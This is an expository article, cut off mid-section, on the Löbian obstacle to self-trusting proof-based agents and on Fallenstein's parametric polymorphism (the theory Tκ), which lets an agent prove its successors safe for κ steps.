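# Parametric polymorphism and model polymorphism: how a proof-based agent can trust its successors for an unspecified number of steps

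## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot simply trust a copy of itself

Parametric polymorphism is a technique from the theory of self-modifying agents. It lets a program that acts only on mathematical proofs approve successors that reason just as it does. Benja Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, proposed that every program in a chain of successors use the same axioms, that these axioms mention a number κ of unspecified size, and that each program prove its successor safe for κ steps. Model polymorphism, a variant, counts large cardinals instead of steps. Large cardinals are infinite sizes so great that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist.

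Both techniques respond to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose a program will replace itself with an improved version only after proving that the new version will do no harm. The new version will also act only after proving that its action is harmless. The obvious way to prove the new version safe relies on the premise that whatever it proves is true, but no such program can prove this about the axioms it uses itself, unless those axioms contradict each other. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents "tiling" if they can approve building very similar agents with very similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. According to the forum announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the two refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a November 2012 workshop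 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

### Theories, proofs and truth

In this literature, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check such a list mechanically, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes as a requirement in its definition of a formal system. Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, is a theory with axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. By induction, a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and if, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds of the next. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is far stronger than PA and more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

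A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. For statements about numbers, "true" means true in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" gives a theory that is also consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false. The structures that satisfy this theory contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2, ..., and one of these extras counts as the proof of a contradiction. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong about what some computer programs do.

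Theories can also describe proofs. Logicians code every string of symbols as a number, so that "this list is a proof of φ in the theory T" becomes a statement about two numbers, which a computer can check. The provability box, □<sub>T</sub>φ, abbreviates "some number codes a proof of φ in T". When T proves φ, it also proves □<sub>T</sub>φ, because checking an actual proof is a computation that T can reproduce. The trouble lies in the opposite direction, where someone reasoning inside T knows only that a proof of φ exists, or supposes that one does, and wants to conclude φ. The axioms that license this step make up the soundness schema for T. There is one for each formula φ:

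□<sub>T</sub>φ → φ

In the slightly stronger form that agents need, φ may contain a variable: for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).

### What a parent must prove before it builds a child

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's toy agent has a goal G and a default outcome ∅, the harmless state that remains when the agent finds no proof and does nothing. Write do(b) for "the agent performs action b". The agent performs b only after it has found a proof, in its own theory, of

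do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)

where ∨ means "or". A missed proof costs an opportunity and nothing worse. The criterion makes no exception for the building of agents. A parent that wants to construct a child must prove that constructing it leads to G or leaves things at ∅.

The parent uses a theory T, and the child applies the same criterion with proofs in a theory T′. The parent needs to prove in T that, if it builds the child, the following holds.

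1. For every action b open to the child, if the child does b, then □<sub>T′</sub>(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)). The parent reads this off the child's program, whose motors move only after its proof checker has accepted a proof.
2. For every such b, if □<sub>T′</sub>(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)), then do(b) → (∅ ∨ G). *This step needs the soundness schema for T′.*
3. So for every b, if the child does b, the result is ∅ or G.
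4. If the child does nothing, the result is ∅. This too follows from the child's design.
5. The child either does something or does nothing, so the result is ∅ or G.

Line 5 meets the criterion, so the parent may build the child. The parent needs no separate argument about grandchildren, because building a grandchild is one of the actions b, and the child will have to prove that safe too.

In this argument, the child's actions appear only after the words "for every". Yudkowsky explained why in the comments under Fallenstein's post. A parent that works out each of the child's moves in advance has already done the child's thinking, so the child cannot be smarter than the parent, and the case of interest is agents that build agents with more memory and faster processors. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule, the Vingean principle, which says that the child's actions and sensor readings should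 not appear outside quantifiers. A counting argument supports the rule. A child with 20 on-off sensors can receive 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different inputs, and a parent that reasons case by case must multiply that figure by the number of possible actions and the number of states of the world. Each further sensor doubles the total, so a parent limited to this method could build only children far smaller than itself.

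Line 2 differs from the others because it concerns the reliability of a theory. Lines 1 and 4 are facts about a program, which the parent can inspect, and lines 3 and 5 are elementary logic. A human designer accepts line 2 without much thought, since people who use PA or ZFC believe that the theorems are true. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) stress this gap between designer and agent. They would like an agent to justify a successor with the same argument its designers used to justify the agent.

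### Löb's theorem

The natural choice is T′ = T. The parent and child then reason in the same way, so the parent has no reason to trust the child's proofs less than its own. With this choice, line 2 requires T to prove its own soundness, at least for statements of the form do(b) → (∅ ∨ G).

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that this is impossible in every case where it would be useful. Let T be any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. For every statement A,

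if T proves □<sub>T</sub>A → A, then T proves A.

PA's theorems are all true of the natural numbers, so every instance of the soundness schema for PA, "if A is provable, then A", is true. But PA proves such an instance only when it also proves A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the special case in which A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which expresses the consistency of T. If T is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove its own consistency.

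*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains Löb's theorem through a mock proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus", and suppose that S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so there is a Santa Claus. This shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is exactly what S claims. So S is true without any assumption, and Santa Claus exists. This proof cannot be carried out in arithmetic, because the language of arithmetic cannot express "true". It can express "provable in T", however, and Gödel's coding yields a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable in T, then A". Using this sentence, T can prove that if S is provable, then A is provable, but the argument still needs the step from "A is provable" to "A". For any sentence A, if T is given that step, the argument goes through and T proves A.

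If T is an ordinary theory like PA or ZFC, line 2 is unavailable, so the parent will not build even an exact copy of itself. If the designers use Gödel's methods to write the full schema for T into T, T becomes inconsistent and proves that every action is safe. If they add only the instances that line 2 uses, then by Löb's theorem T proves do(b) → (∅ ∨ G) for every action b open to the child, including catastrophic ones, because the proof does not depend on what b does.

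Fallenstein and Soares show that the same obstacle arises when the simplified choice between G and ∅ is replaced by expected utility. Their agent has an untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fixed fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the check fails. To show that a successor of this design will do at least as well as its own fallback, the agent needs the soundness schema at the same point as before. If the agent and its successor use the same theory, Löb's theorem forces that theory to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. They find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. An agent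 cannot avoid the obstacle by leaving its code unchanged, because in their model that is also a choice of successor. They add that the obstacle can be useful, because an agent that fully trusted its later self could put off pressing a button forever.

A looser criterion might seem to offer a way out. Call an action acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves it acceptable:

ψ(x) ↔ safe(x) ∨ □<sub>T</sub>ψ(x)

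The regress need not end in a real proof of safety. The definition gives □<sub>T</sub>ψ(x) → ψ(x), so by Löb's theorem ψ(x) holds for every x, and an agent with this criterion accepts anything. In continuing work on repairs of this general kind, Payor (2025) reports in *Working through a small tiling result* that basic tiling seems possible if an agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

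### A chain of weaker theories

When a theory cannot prove its own soundness, a stronger theory can. Let T<sub>0</sub> be a base theory, and let T<sub>n+1</sub> be T<sub>n</sub> plus the soundness schema for T<sub>n</sub>. When T<sub>0</sub> is PA, every theory in this tower is sound, because each new axiom is a true statement about a sound theory. Fallenstein and Soares take T<sub>0</sub> to be ZFC. In that case, the usual guarantee of consistency is the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of set theory.

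If the parent uses T<sub>7</sub> and the child uses T<sub>6</sub>, line 2 is an axiom of T<sub>7</sub> and the proof succeeds. The T<sub>6</sub> agent can build a T<sub>5</sub> agent in the same way, and so on until the seventh rewrite, when a T<sub>1</sub> agent builds a T<sub>0</sub> agent. The T<sub>0</sub> agent can still act on its proofs, but it has no soundness axioms left, so it cannot approve any successor by this argument.

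Fallenstein's 2012 post turns the same chain into a game. In each round, an opponent presents a program, and the player may take the winnings, double the score or self-destruct. If the player doubles, the program just presented makes the player's next move, so the player must accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs with the same property. The program AI(n) searches an extremely long but finite list of theorems of the n-th theory over PA, and doubles if it finds a theorem that the new program is safe. AI(7) accepts AI(6) but refuses AI(7). Even if the opponent presents AI(6), AI(5) and so on in order, AI(0) "has run out of math to believe in", as Fallenstein put it, after the score has grown by a factor of 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128.

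Each child in the chain can also prove less than its parent. The hydra game illustrates the loss. A player cuts heads off a branching tree that sprouts new branches after each cut, and eventually wins no matter how badly they choose. PA can prove this for any particular height of tree, but not for all heights at once. T<sub>1</sub>, which is built over PA, can prove it for all heights, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height and then uses the soundness schema for PA to conclude that the result is true for each height. A T<sub>1</sub> agent that hands over to a T<sub>0</sub> agent gives up that theorem and everything else that depends on the schema.

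A larger starting number only delays the failure, so one could try starting from something infinite. Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Let T<sub>ω</sub> contain the axioms of every T<sub>n</sub>, let T<sub>ω+1</sub> add the soundness schema for T<sub>ω</sub>, and continue. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* builds a similar sequence with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas. Such a sequence can be extended very far, but not forever, and Gödel's theorem applies to each theory in it.

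A T<sub>ω</sub> agent can approve a child that uses T<sub>n</sub> for any finite n, but it must pick a specific n. Suppose the first agent uses T<sub>ω+2</sub>. It builds a T<sub>ω+1</sub> agent, which builds a T<sub>ω</sub> agent, which picks a million and builds a T<sub>1,000,000</sub> agent. A million more rewrites lead down to T<sub>0</sub>, for a total of 1,000,003. Starting from a higher ordinal would let the agents put off choosing a finite number, or make several such choices along the way. But each child must still have a smaller index than its parent, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. An infinite starting index therefore allows a chain whose length isn't fixed in advance, but the chain is still finite.

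Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built an endless chain of theories another way, using indices that go up: T<sub>0</sub> trusts T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>1</sub> trusts T<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The plain version fails because T<sub>0</sub> can translate its own proofs into T<sub>1</sub> by raising every index by one, and so ends up trusting itself. To fix this, they added a condition to each axiom, so that T<sub>n</sub> trusts T<sub>n+1</sub> only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. PA can prove that this condition holds for each individual n but not for all n at once, which blocks the translation. But the resulting T<sub>0</sub> is unsound, because it proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next, but only for Π1 statements (claims that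 every natural number has some property a computer can check), and every agent uses a different theory.

A simpler approach is to let a program recognise itself. A program can contain a description of its own code, and Fallenstein noted that one could write a player that automatically accepts exact copies of itself. Wei Dai, in the comments, extended this to a player that also accepts faster versions and versions that search longer lists of theorems. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent treats "modify myself" and "do something in the world" as different kinds of decision. If it assembled a copy of itself out of transistors, it would not automatically accept the copy. Another commenter replied with a version of the game in which self-recognition succeeds even though no program can work out its successors' moves in advance. This answers the concern that self-recognition might depend on predicting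 those moves, but the agent still treats modifying itself differently from acting in the world.

Fallenstein wanted an agent that could use general reasoning, as the AI(n) programs do, and still approve an indefinitely long line of variants of itself. The finite tower has general reasoning and sound theories, but each generation needs a different theory, and the tower has only finitely many. This leaves open whether all the agents in such a line can use the same sound theory.

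## The theory Tκ: one set of axioms with an unknown number in it

They can if the theory's trust in its own proofs depends on a number, κ, whose value the theory does not determine. This theory is called T<sub>κ</sub>. Roughly, under its extra axioms, if κ is greater than 0, then whatever T<sub>κ</sub> proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Each use of these axioms lowers the number by one, just as each generation in the tower of theories lowered the index by one, but the axioms stay the same.

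### Where the idea came from

Löb's theorem rests on a diagonal argument, in which a statement or object refers to itself in a damaging way. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein observed that mathematicians usually get around results of this kind by replacing a single object with a hierarchy. For example, no reasonably rich language can define truth for its own sentences, but a second language can define truth for the first, a third for the second, and so on. The tower T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, ... does the same for provability. Fallenstein added that researchers in several fields get a little further by using single objects that exist on many levels of a hierarchy at once.

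For example, let id be the function that returns its input unchanged. In a programming language with simple types, every function accepts inputs of one fixed type. If id accepts numbers, it cannot accept itself, because a function is not a number. A more flexible language gives id the type "from α to α, for any type α", so id(id) makes sense. Both copies of id have the same program text, but α stands for the numbers in the inner copy and for the functions from numbers to numbers in the outer one.

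The computer scientist Christopher Strachey introduced the term "parametric polymorphism" in 1967 for programs that work uniformly over types. A function that computes the length of a list is an example, since it does the same thing whatever the list contains. Strachey contrasted this with ad hoc polymorphism, where one name covers unrelated operations, as "plus" may mean addition for numbers and something different for strings of text. Fallenstein borrowed "parametric polymorphism" for a theory with one fixed text that makes sense at every level of the tower.

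The first version, PA<sub>K</sub>, still relied on the tower. It added a constant K to Peano arithmetic and, for each formula C without K, the axiom "if the K-th theory in the tower proves C, then C". Fallenstein wanted to show that a program using PA<sub>K</sub> would approve a copy of itself, but the proof had a gap. The proof had to restate a quoted statement about K for K − 1. Fallenstein's method inserted a numeral, such as the numeral for 6, but K − 1 is an expression whose value the theory does not determine. A commenter's questions exposed the mistake.

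Fallenstein's repair built the replacement of K by K − 1 into the axioms. In a draft of *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, posted as a comment a day later, Fallenstein dropped the tower and had the theory refer to its own proofs. Fallenstein soon noticed that the argument needed a claim about all programs at once, which these axioms could not yield because they covered only complete sentences. The finished post (2012) fixed this by allowing formulas with a variable. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers adapted the construction to agents that pursue a goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents contains that version, with κ in place of K and a general theory T in place of PA.

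### The axioms

Let T be a theory that contains PA and proves only truths about the natural numbers. Add the constant κ to its language, so that T's general principles, such as induction, also cover formulas that contain κ. Then, for every formula φ(x), add the axiom

∀x: κ > 0 → (□<sub>Tκ</sub>φ(x) → φ(x)[κ := κ−1])

The last part, φ(x)[κ := κ−1], is the formula φ(x) with every κ replaced by κ−1. The whole formula means that, for every number x, if κ is greater than 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ−1 in place of κ.

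Suppose computer programs are numbered, and let φ(x) be "program x runs for at least κ steps". By the axiom, if κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves that program 12 runs for at least κ steps, then program 12 runs for at least κ − 1 steps. If φ does not contain κ, replacing κ with κ − 1 changes nothing, and the axiom is the instance □<sub>Tκ</sub>φ → φ of the soundness schema, conditional on κ > 0.

Inside the box, unlike outside it, κ is only a letter. The statement □<sub>Tκ</sub>φ means that some number codes a proof of a certain string of symbols. Even if the string contains κ, the statement is about the string and not the number κ, just as "'Paris' has five letters" is about a word and not a city. So □<sub>Tκ</sub>φ is κ-free, and its truth does not depend on the value of κ. The variable x does keep its value inside the box, so when x is 12, the string contains the numeral for 12.

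The κ in the name T<sub>κ</sub> is only a label, so T<sub>κ</sub> is a single theory and not the κ-th theory in a tower. Its definition is self-referential, because its axioms mention proofs in T<sub>κ</sub>. Gödel's coding allows this for the same reason that a program can contain a description of its own code. One writes a program that recognises the axioms, and the axioms refer to that program by its code number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain has a similar circularity, since each theory's axioms mention the next theory and there is no last theory. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

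### Why every theorem is true, whatever number κ is

T<sub>κ</sub> is sound in a strong sense, because all its theorems are true whichever natural number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number, starting at 0.

Suppose κ is 0. The extra axioms all begin "if κ > 0", which is then false, so they are vacuously true. The axioms of T are true by assumption. The rules of logic preserve truth, so every theorem of T<sub>κ</sub> is true when κ is 0.

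Let κ be 1. Then κ > 0 and κ − 1 is 0, so the extra axioms mean that if T<sub>κ</sub> proves a statement, the statement is true when κ is 0. The previous paragraph showed this, so the axioms are true when κ is 1, and so are all the theorems.

Let κ be 2. The extra axioms then mean that any statement T<sub>κ</sub> proves is true when κ is 1. This is already established, so every theorem is also true when κ is 2.

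The general step has the same form. Assume that every theorem of T<sub>κ</sub> is true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. Suppose that T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(m) for some formula φ(x) and some number m.

1. By assumption, φ(m) is true when κ is n.
2. The formula φ(m)[κ := κ−1] makes the same claim when κ is n + 1 as φ(m) makes when κ is n, because κ − 1 is then n.
3. So φ(m)[κ := κ−1] is true when κ is n + 1, as the axiom requires.

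This holds for every φ and m, so all the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and hence all the theorems are too. By induction, the result holds for every natural number.

Line 1 relies on the set of proofs staying the same when κ changes. It does stay the same, because a proof is a list of strings that a computer can check without looking up a value for κ. The value of κ affects only what the theorems mean. The argument needs a fixed set of proofs because the supposition that T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(m) is made with κ equal to n + 1, while the assumption concerns theorems when κ is n. If a larger κ allowed new proofs, φ(m) might be a theorem at n + 1 but not at n, and the argument would fail.

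The argument also relies on the standard model. It checks each axiom one number m at a time, and this covers every case only because every ordinary natural number has a numeral. In a structure with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2, ..., some values of x would have no numeral.

If T<sub>κ</sub> proves that a program is safe for κ steps, someone reasoning outside the theory can conclude that the program is safe for every finite number of steps. Similarly, in ordinary mathematics, a proof that begins "let n be a natural number" and assumes nothing more about n holds for all natural numbers.

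The theory itself cannot take this last step from κ to all numbers. A theorem about a constant can be generalised to all numbers only when the axioms place no special conditions on that constant, and the axioms of T<sub>κ</sub> do place special conditions on κ. As the next part shows, T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if κ > 0, then T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent". If it could generalise this to "for every n, if n > 0, then T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent", it could set n to 1 and prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

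### How the theory avoids Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem still applies to T<sub>κ</sub>, so T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if φ is provable in T<sub>κ</sub>, then φ" only when it also proves φ. This causes no trouble, because the extra axioms never give that implication unconditionally.

Let φ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It does not contain κ, so the axiom reads: if κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, T<sub>κ</sub> can conclude

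κ > 0 → T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent

To drop the condition, T<sub>κ</sub> would have to prove κ > 0. It cannot, because all its theorems are true when κ is 0, and κ > 0 is false in that case. It also cannot prove κ = 0, because all its theorems are true when κ is 1 as well. More generally, for any particular number n, it proves neither κ > n nor κ ≤ n.

Following the mock proof about Santa Claus shows where Löb's argument fails in T<sub>κ</sub>. Let A be any κ-free statement, and let S be the sentence equivalent to "if S is provable in T<sub>κ</sub>, then A". T<sub>κ</sub> can still prove that if S is provable, then A is provable. If κ > 0, an axiom gives A from "A is provable". So T<sub>κ</sub> proves that if κ > 0 and S is provable, then A, which is equivalent to "if κ > 0, then S". The next step of Löb's argument requires a proof of S itself, but T<sub>κ</sub> has proved only "if κ > 0,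 then S", so the argument cannot reach A.

Replacing κ with a number such as 15 in the axioms of T<sub>κ</sub> produces a new theory that asserts the soundness of T<sub>κ</sub> for κ-free statements, just as T<sub>1</sub> does for T<sub>0</sub>. A commenter on *How to cheat Löb's theorem* suspected that this substitution would expose a hidden contradiction. The condition becomes 15 > 0, which is trivially true, so the κ-free axioms become "if φ is provable, then φ". This looks like the inconsistent theory that contains its own soundness schema. But "provable" still refers to proofs in T<sub>κ</sub>, because the κ inside the box is part of a quoted string and is not replaced. Fallenstein similarly told another commenter that adding the axiom κ = 12 produces a new sound theory, which proves the old one consistent.

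The difference matters because a theory that both fixed κ and referred to its own proofs would be inconsistent. An example is a theory U that contains the axiom κ = 12 and the extra axioms, rewritten to refer to proofs in U.

1. U proves κ = 12.
2. So U proves that U proves κ = 12, by checking the proof.
3. Since 12 > 0, the extra axiom for the formula κ = 12 applies, and U proves κ − 1 = 12.
4. So U proves κ = 13, which contradicts line 1.

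The soundness proof would fail for U at its starting point, because the axiom κ = 12 is false when κ is 0.

The axioms need both the condition κ > 0 and the replacement of κ by κ − 1. If we dropped only the condition, the axiom for the contradiction 0 = 1 would be "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". The theory would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

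Suppose the axioms kept the condition but not the replacement of κ by κ − 1, so that they read "if κ > 0 and φ is provable, then φ". Let φ be the statement κ = 0, and suppose it is provable. If κ > 0, the axiom gives κ = 0; otherwise κ is already 0. The theory therefore proves "if κ = 0 is provable, then κ = 0", and by Löb's theorem it proves κ = 0. This theory would be consistent, but it would prove that its extra axioms have no content. With the replacement, the axiom gives only κ − 1 = 0, so the same argument in T<sub>κ</sub> shows only that κ is at most 1 if κ = 0 is provable, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

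### κ counts levels of trust

The axioms say more than that T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent if κ > 0. Choose a number n, and let φ be the statement "not κ > n". With κ − 1 in place of κ, it becomes "not κ − 1 > n", which is the same as "not κ > n + 1". The axiom therefore says:

If κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves "not κ > n", then not κ > n + 1.

Now suppose that κ > n + 1. Then κ > 0 also holds, and the conclusion of the axiom is false, so T<sub>κ</sub> does not prove "not κ > n". A theory that cannot refute a statement stays consistent when the statement is added as an axiom. So T<sub>κ</sub> proves

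κ > n + 1 → the theory T<sub>κ</sub> plus "κ > n" is consistent

For n = 0, this means that if κ > 1, then T<sub>κ</sub> plus "κ > 0" is consistent. That theory proves that T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent. For n = 1, it means that if κ > 2, then T<sub>κ</sub> plus "κ > 1" is consistent, and that theory proves that T<sub>κ</sub> plus "κ > 0" is consistent. Each increase of 1 in κ adds another level to this chain of consistency statements.

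These layers match the tower T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, ..., taking T<sub>0</sub> to be the base theory T. If κ > 0, the extra axioms imply, for each κ-free statement, that it is true if T<sub>κ</sub> proves it. T<sub>κ</sub> proves everything that T proves, so this includes the soundness schema for T. Adding κ > 0 to T<sub>κ</sub> therefore gives a theory at least as strong as T<sub>1</sub>.

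Suppose next that κ > 1, and let ψ be a κ-free statement that T<sub>1</sub> proves.

1. T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if κ > 0, then ψ", because T<sub>κ</sub> together with κ > 0 proves everything that T<sub>1</sub> proves.
2. By the extra axiom for this statement, if κ − 1 > 0, then ψ.
3. κ − 1 is greater than 0, so ψ is true.

We can carry out this reasoning inside T<sub>κ</sub>, because line 1 uses a mechanical way of converting one proof into another. So T<sub>κ</sub> with the added axiom κ > 1 proves the soundness schema for T<sub>1</sub>, which gives it the strength of T<sub>2</sub>. Repeating the argument shows that adding κ > n gives at least the strength of T<sub>n+1</sub>.

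Even if κ is 1, the word "provable" can be removed from a statement any number of times, so κ does not count these removals. Suppose T<sub>κ</sub> proves that T<sub>κ</sub> proves ψ, where ψ is κ-free. The statement "T<sub>κ</sub> proves ψ" is also κ-free, so the axioms first give that statement and then ψ, and κ is still 1. A larger κ is necessary when the proof itself relied on κ > 0. Suppose T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if κ > 0, then ψ". If κ is 1, the axiom gives only "if 0 > 0, then ψ", which is true whether or not ψ is. If κ is 2, it gives "if 1 > 0, then ψ", and therefore ψ.

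For any particular value of κ, these levels run out at 0, as the finite tower does. An infinite sequence of theories would avoid this, but *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that no computer can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A 2-consistent theory has no contradictions and no false theorems of certain kinds. Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and a theory that fully trusts another, by proving the full soundness schema for it, also proves it 2-consistent. So a computer cannot list an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each fully trusts the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain has full trust at each link, so the false theorem in it was unavoidable.

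Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps the chain's condition about set theory but requires each theory to prove only that the next is consistent, so trust in the sequence covers only Π1 statements. From some point on, all the theories in the sequence have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. T<sub>κ</sub> has a soundness axiom for every formula, but these axioms require κ > 0 and lose one step.

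### Nothing new about κ-free statements

The extra strength of T<sub>κ</sub> is always conditional on κ > 0. Any structure that satisfies T, including one with extra "numbers", also satisfies T<sub>κ</sub> if we let κ be its 0. The axioms of T still hold, because a formula about κ becomes a formula about 0. The extra axioms hold too, because they apply only if κ > 0, which is false.

T<sub>κ</sub> proves no κ-free statement that T does not prove. Suppose that T does not prove some κ-free statement ψ. By Gödel's completeness theorem, some structure satisfies T but makes ψ false. If we let κ be 0 in that structure, it also satisfies T<sub>κ</sub>, and ψ is still false, so T<sub>κ</sub> does not prove ψ. Fallenstein noted this result for T = PA in the discussion of *How to cheat Löb's theorem*.

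We can also show this by editing proofs. In any T<sub>κ</sub> proof of a κ-free statement, we can replace κ with 0 everywhere except in the coded formulas inside boxes. Each extra axiom then begins "if 0 > 0", so T can prove the axiom by itself. Adding those proofs gives a proof of the same statement in T. This also shows that T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent whenever T is, even if T is not sound.

The hydra game illustrates this limit. Let T be PA, which cannot prove that the player wins at every height. T<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove this either, since the result does not mention κ. But T<sub>1</sub> proves it, so T<sub>κ</sub> proves that if κ > 0, the player wins at every height. An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> can find this theorem but cannot prove that κ > 0.

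Setting κ to 1 turns the extra axioms into statements that whatever T<sub>κ</sub> proves is true when κ is 0. T<sub>1</sub> can prove these axioms because it can prove that any proof in T<sub>κ</sub> can be turned into a proof in T of the same statement about 0, and it has the soundness schema for T. In the same way, T<sub>n</sub> can prove the axioms that result from setting κ to n. Together with the result in the other direction, this means that fixing κ at n gives exactly the κ-free theorems of T<sub>n</sub>. So whenever T<sub>κ</sub> proves a statement about κ, T<sub>0</sub> proves it about 0, T<sub>1</sub> proves it about 1, and so on, which means one set of axioms works for every theory in the tower, as one definition of id works for every type.

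The original theory PA<sub>K</sub> was similarly weak. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* points out that the theory proves no K-free statement that T<sub>1</sub> over PA doesn't also prove. Fallenstein suggested strengthening it with the infinitely many axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3, and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough value of K satisfies those, so no proof can reach a contradiction.

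The same addition works for T<sub>κ</sub>, and the enlarged theory proves everything that any T<sub>n</sub> proves. It also settles the hydra game, because it can prove κ > 0. But its extra axioms still refer only to proofs in T<sub>κ</sub>. An agent that used the enlarged theory would therefore have grounds to trust a successor that used T<sub>κ</sub>, but not one that used the enlarged theory. If the axioms referred to the enlarged theory instead, that theory would prove κ > 0, and then its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent.

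## Agents that prove their successors safe for κ steps

Suppose a parent and its child both use T<sub>κ</sub>. The parent can rely on the child's proofs only if κ is greater than 0, and then only with κ − 1 in place of κ. These restrictions don't matter if the parent has to prove safety for only κ steps. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove about the future. If κ is greater than 0, the child's proof covers κ steps, and the parent can rely on it for κ − 1 of them. The remaining step is the one in which the parent builds the child.

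### The argument in Fallenstein's game

The idea first appeared in the game from *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. On each move, a program is shown another program and either doubles the score, takes the winnings or self-destructs. If it doubles, the program it was shown makes the next move. Fallenstein called a program safe for n steps if no sequence of n or fewer moves that begins with that program can end in self-destruction. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program that self-destructs on some input is not safe for even 1 step. A program that never self-destructs, but doubles when shown one that self-destructs on some input, is safe for 1 step but not for 2.

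When the player's program P is presented with a program p, it searches a long list of theorems of T<sub>κ</sub> for "p is safe for κ steps". It doubles if it finds this theorem and takes the winnings otherwise. P can accept a copy of itself if T<sub>κ</sub> has a short proof that P is safe for κ steps.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, so let κ be greater than 0.
2. P never self-destructs, so its own move is harmless.
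3. If P doubles on a program p, then T<sub>κ</sub> proves "p is safe for κ steps".
4. By the extra axiom for this formula, p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
5. P's own move and the κ − 1 moves that begin with p's are all harmless, so P is safe for κ steps.

Line 4 has to hold for every program p at once, so it uses the variable in the axioms. The argument doesn't depend on the length of P's list, so P also accepts a variant of itself that searches a far longer list. The proof also doesn't calculate what P does when it meets itself. That calculation would require going through the whole list, and there would be no reason to expect its result to be among the theorems on the list.

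Fallenstein worried that the first version of this argument was too closely tied to the rounds of the game, and was not sure that it would carry over to agents that maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version, for agents that pursue a goal, replaces the rounds with time.

### What an agent must prove before it acts

Let time run in steps 0, 1, 2, and so on, and call the world safe at a given time if it is then in the default outcome ∅ or in a state that meets the goal G. An agent may perform action b at time t only after it has found a proof in T<sub>κ</sub> of

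do(b, t) → the world is safe at every time u ≤ t + κ

The earlier criterion, do(b) → (∅ ∨ G), treated the outcome as a single fact not tied to a particular time. The new one requires a goal that can be split into a separate claim about each time. This works for safety goals, such as Fallenstein and Soares's example that the AI does not destroy the world up to a given time, but not for a goal such as eventually pressing a button.

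The agent does not need a value for κ to run. When it considers an action at time 12, it looks for a proof of a sentence that ends with "u ≤ 12 + κ", without having to calculate 12 + κ.

In this criterion, κ occurs only in the deadline, not in the parts that describe what the agent does or whether the world is in ∅ or G. When the extra axioms replace κ with κ − 1, they therefore only move the deadline one step earlier.

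### Why the parent can build the child

At time t, a parent considers building a child that follows the same criterion. The parent can establish three facts by inspecting the child's program and the surroundings:

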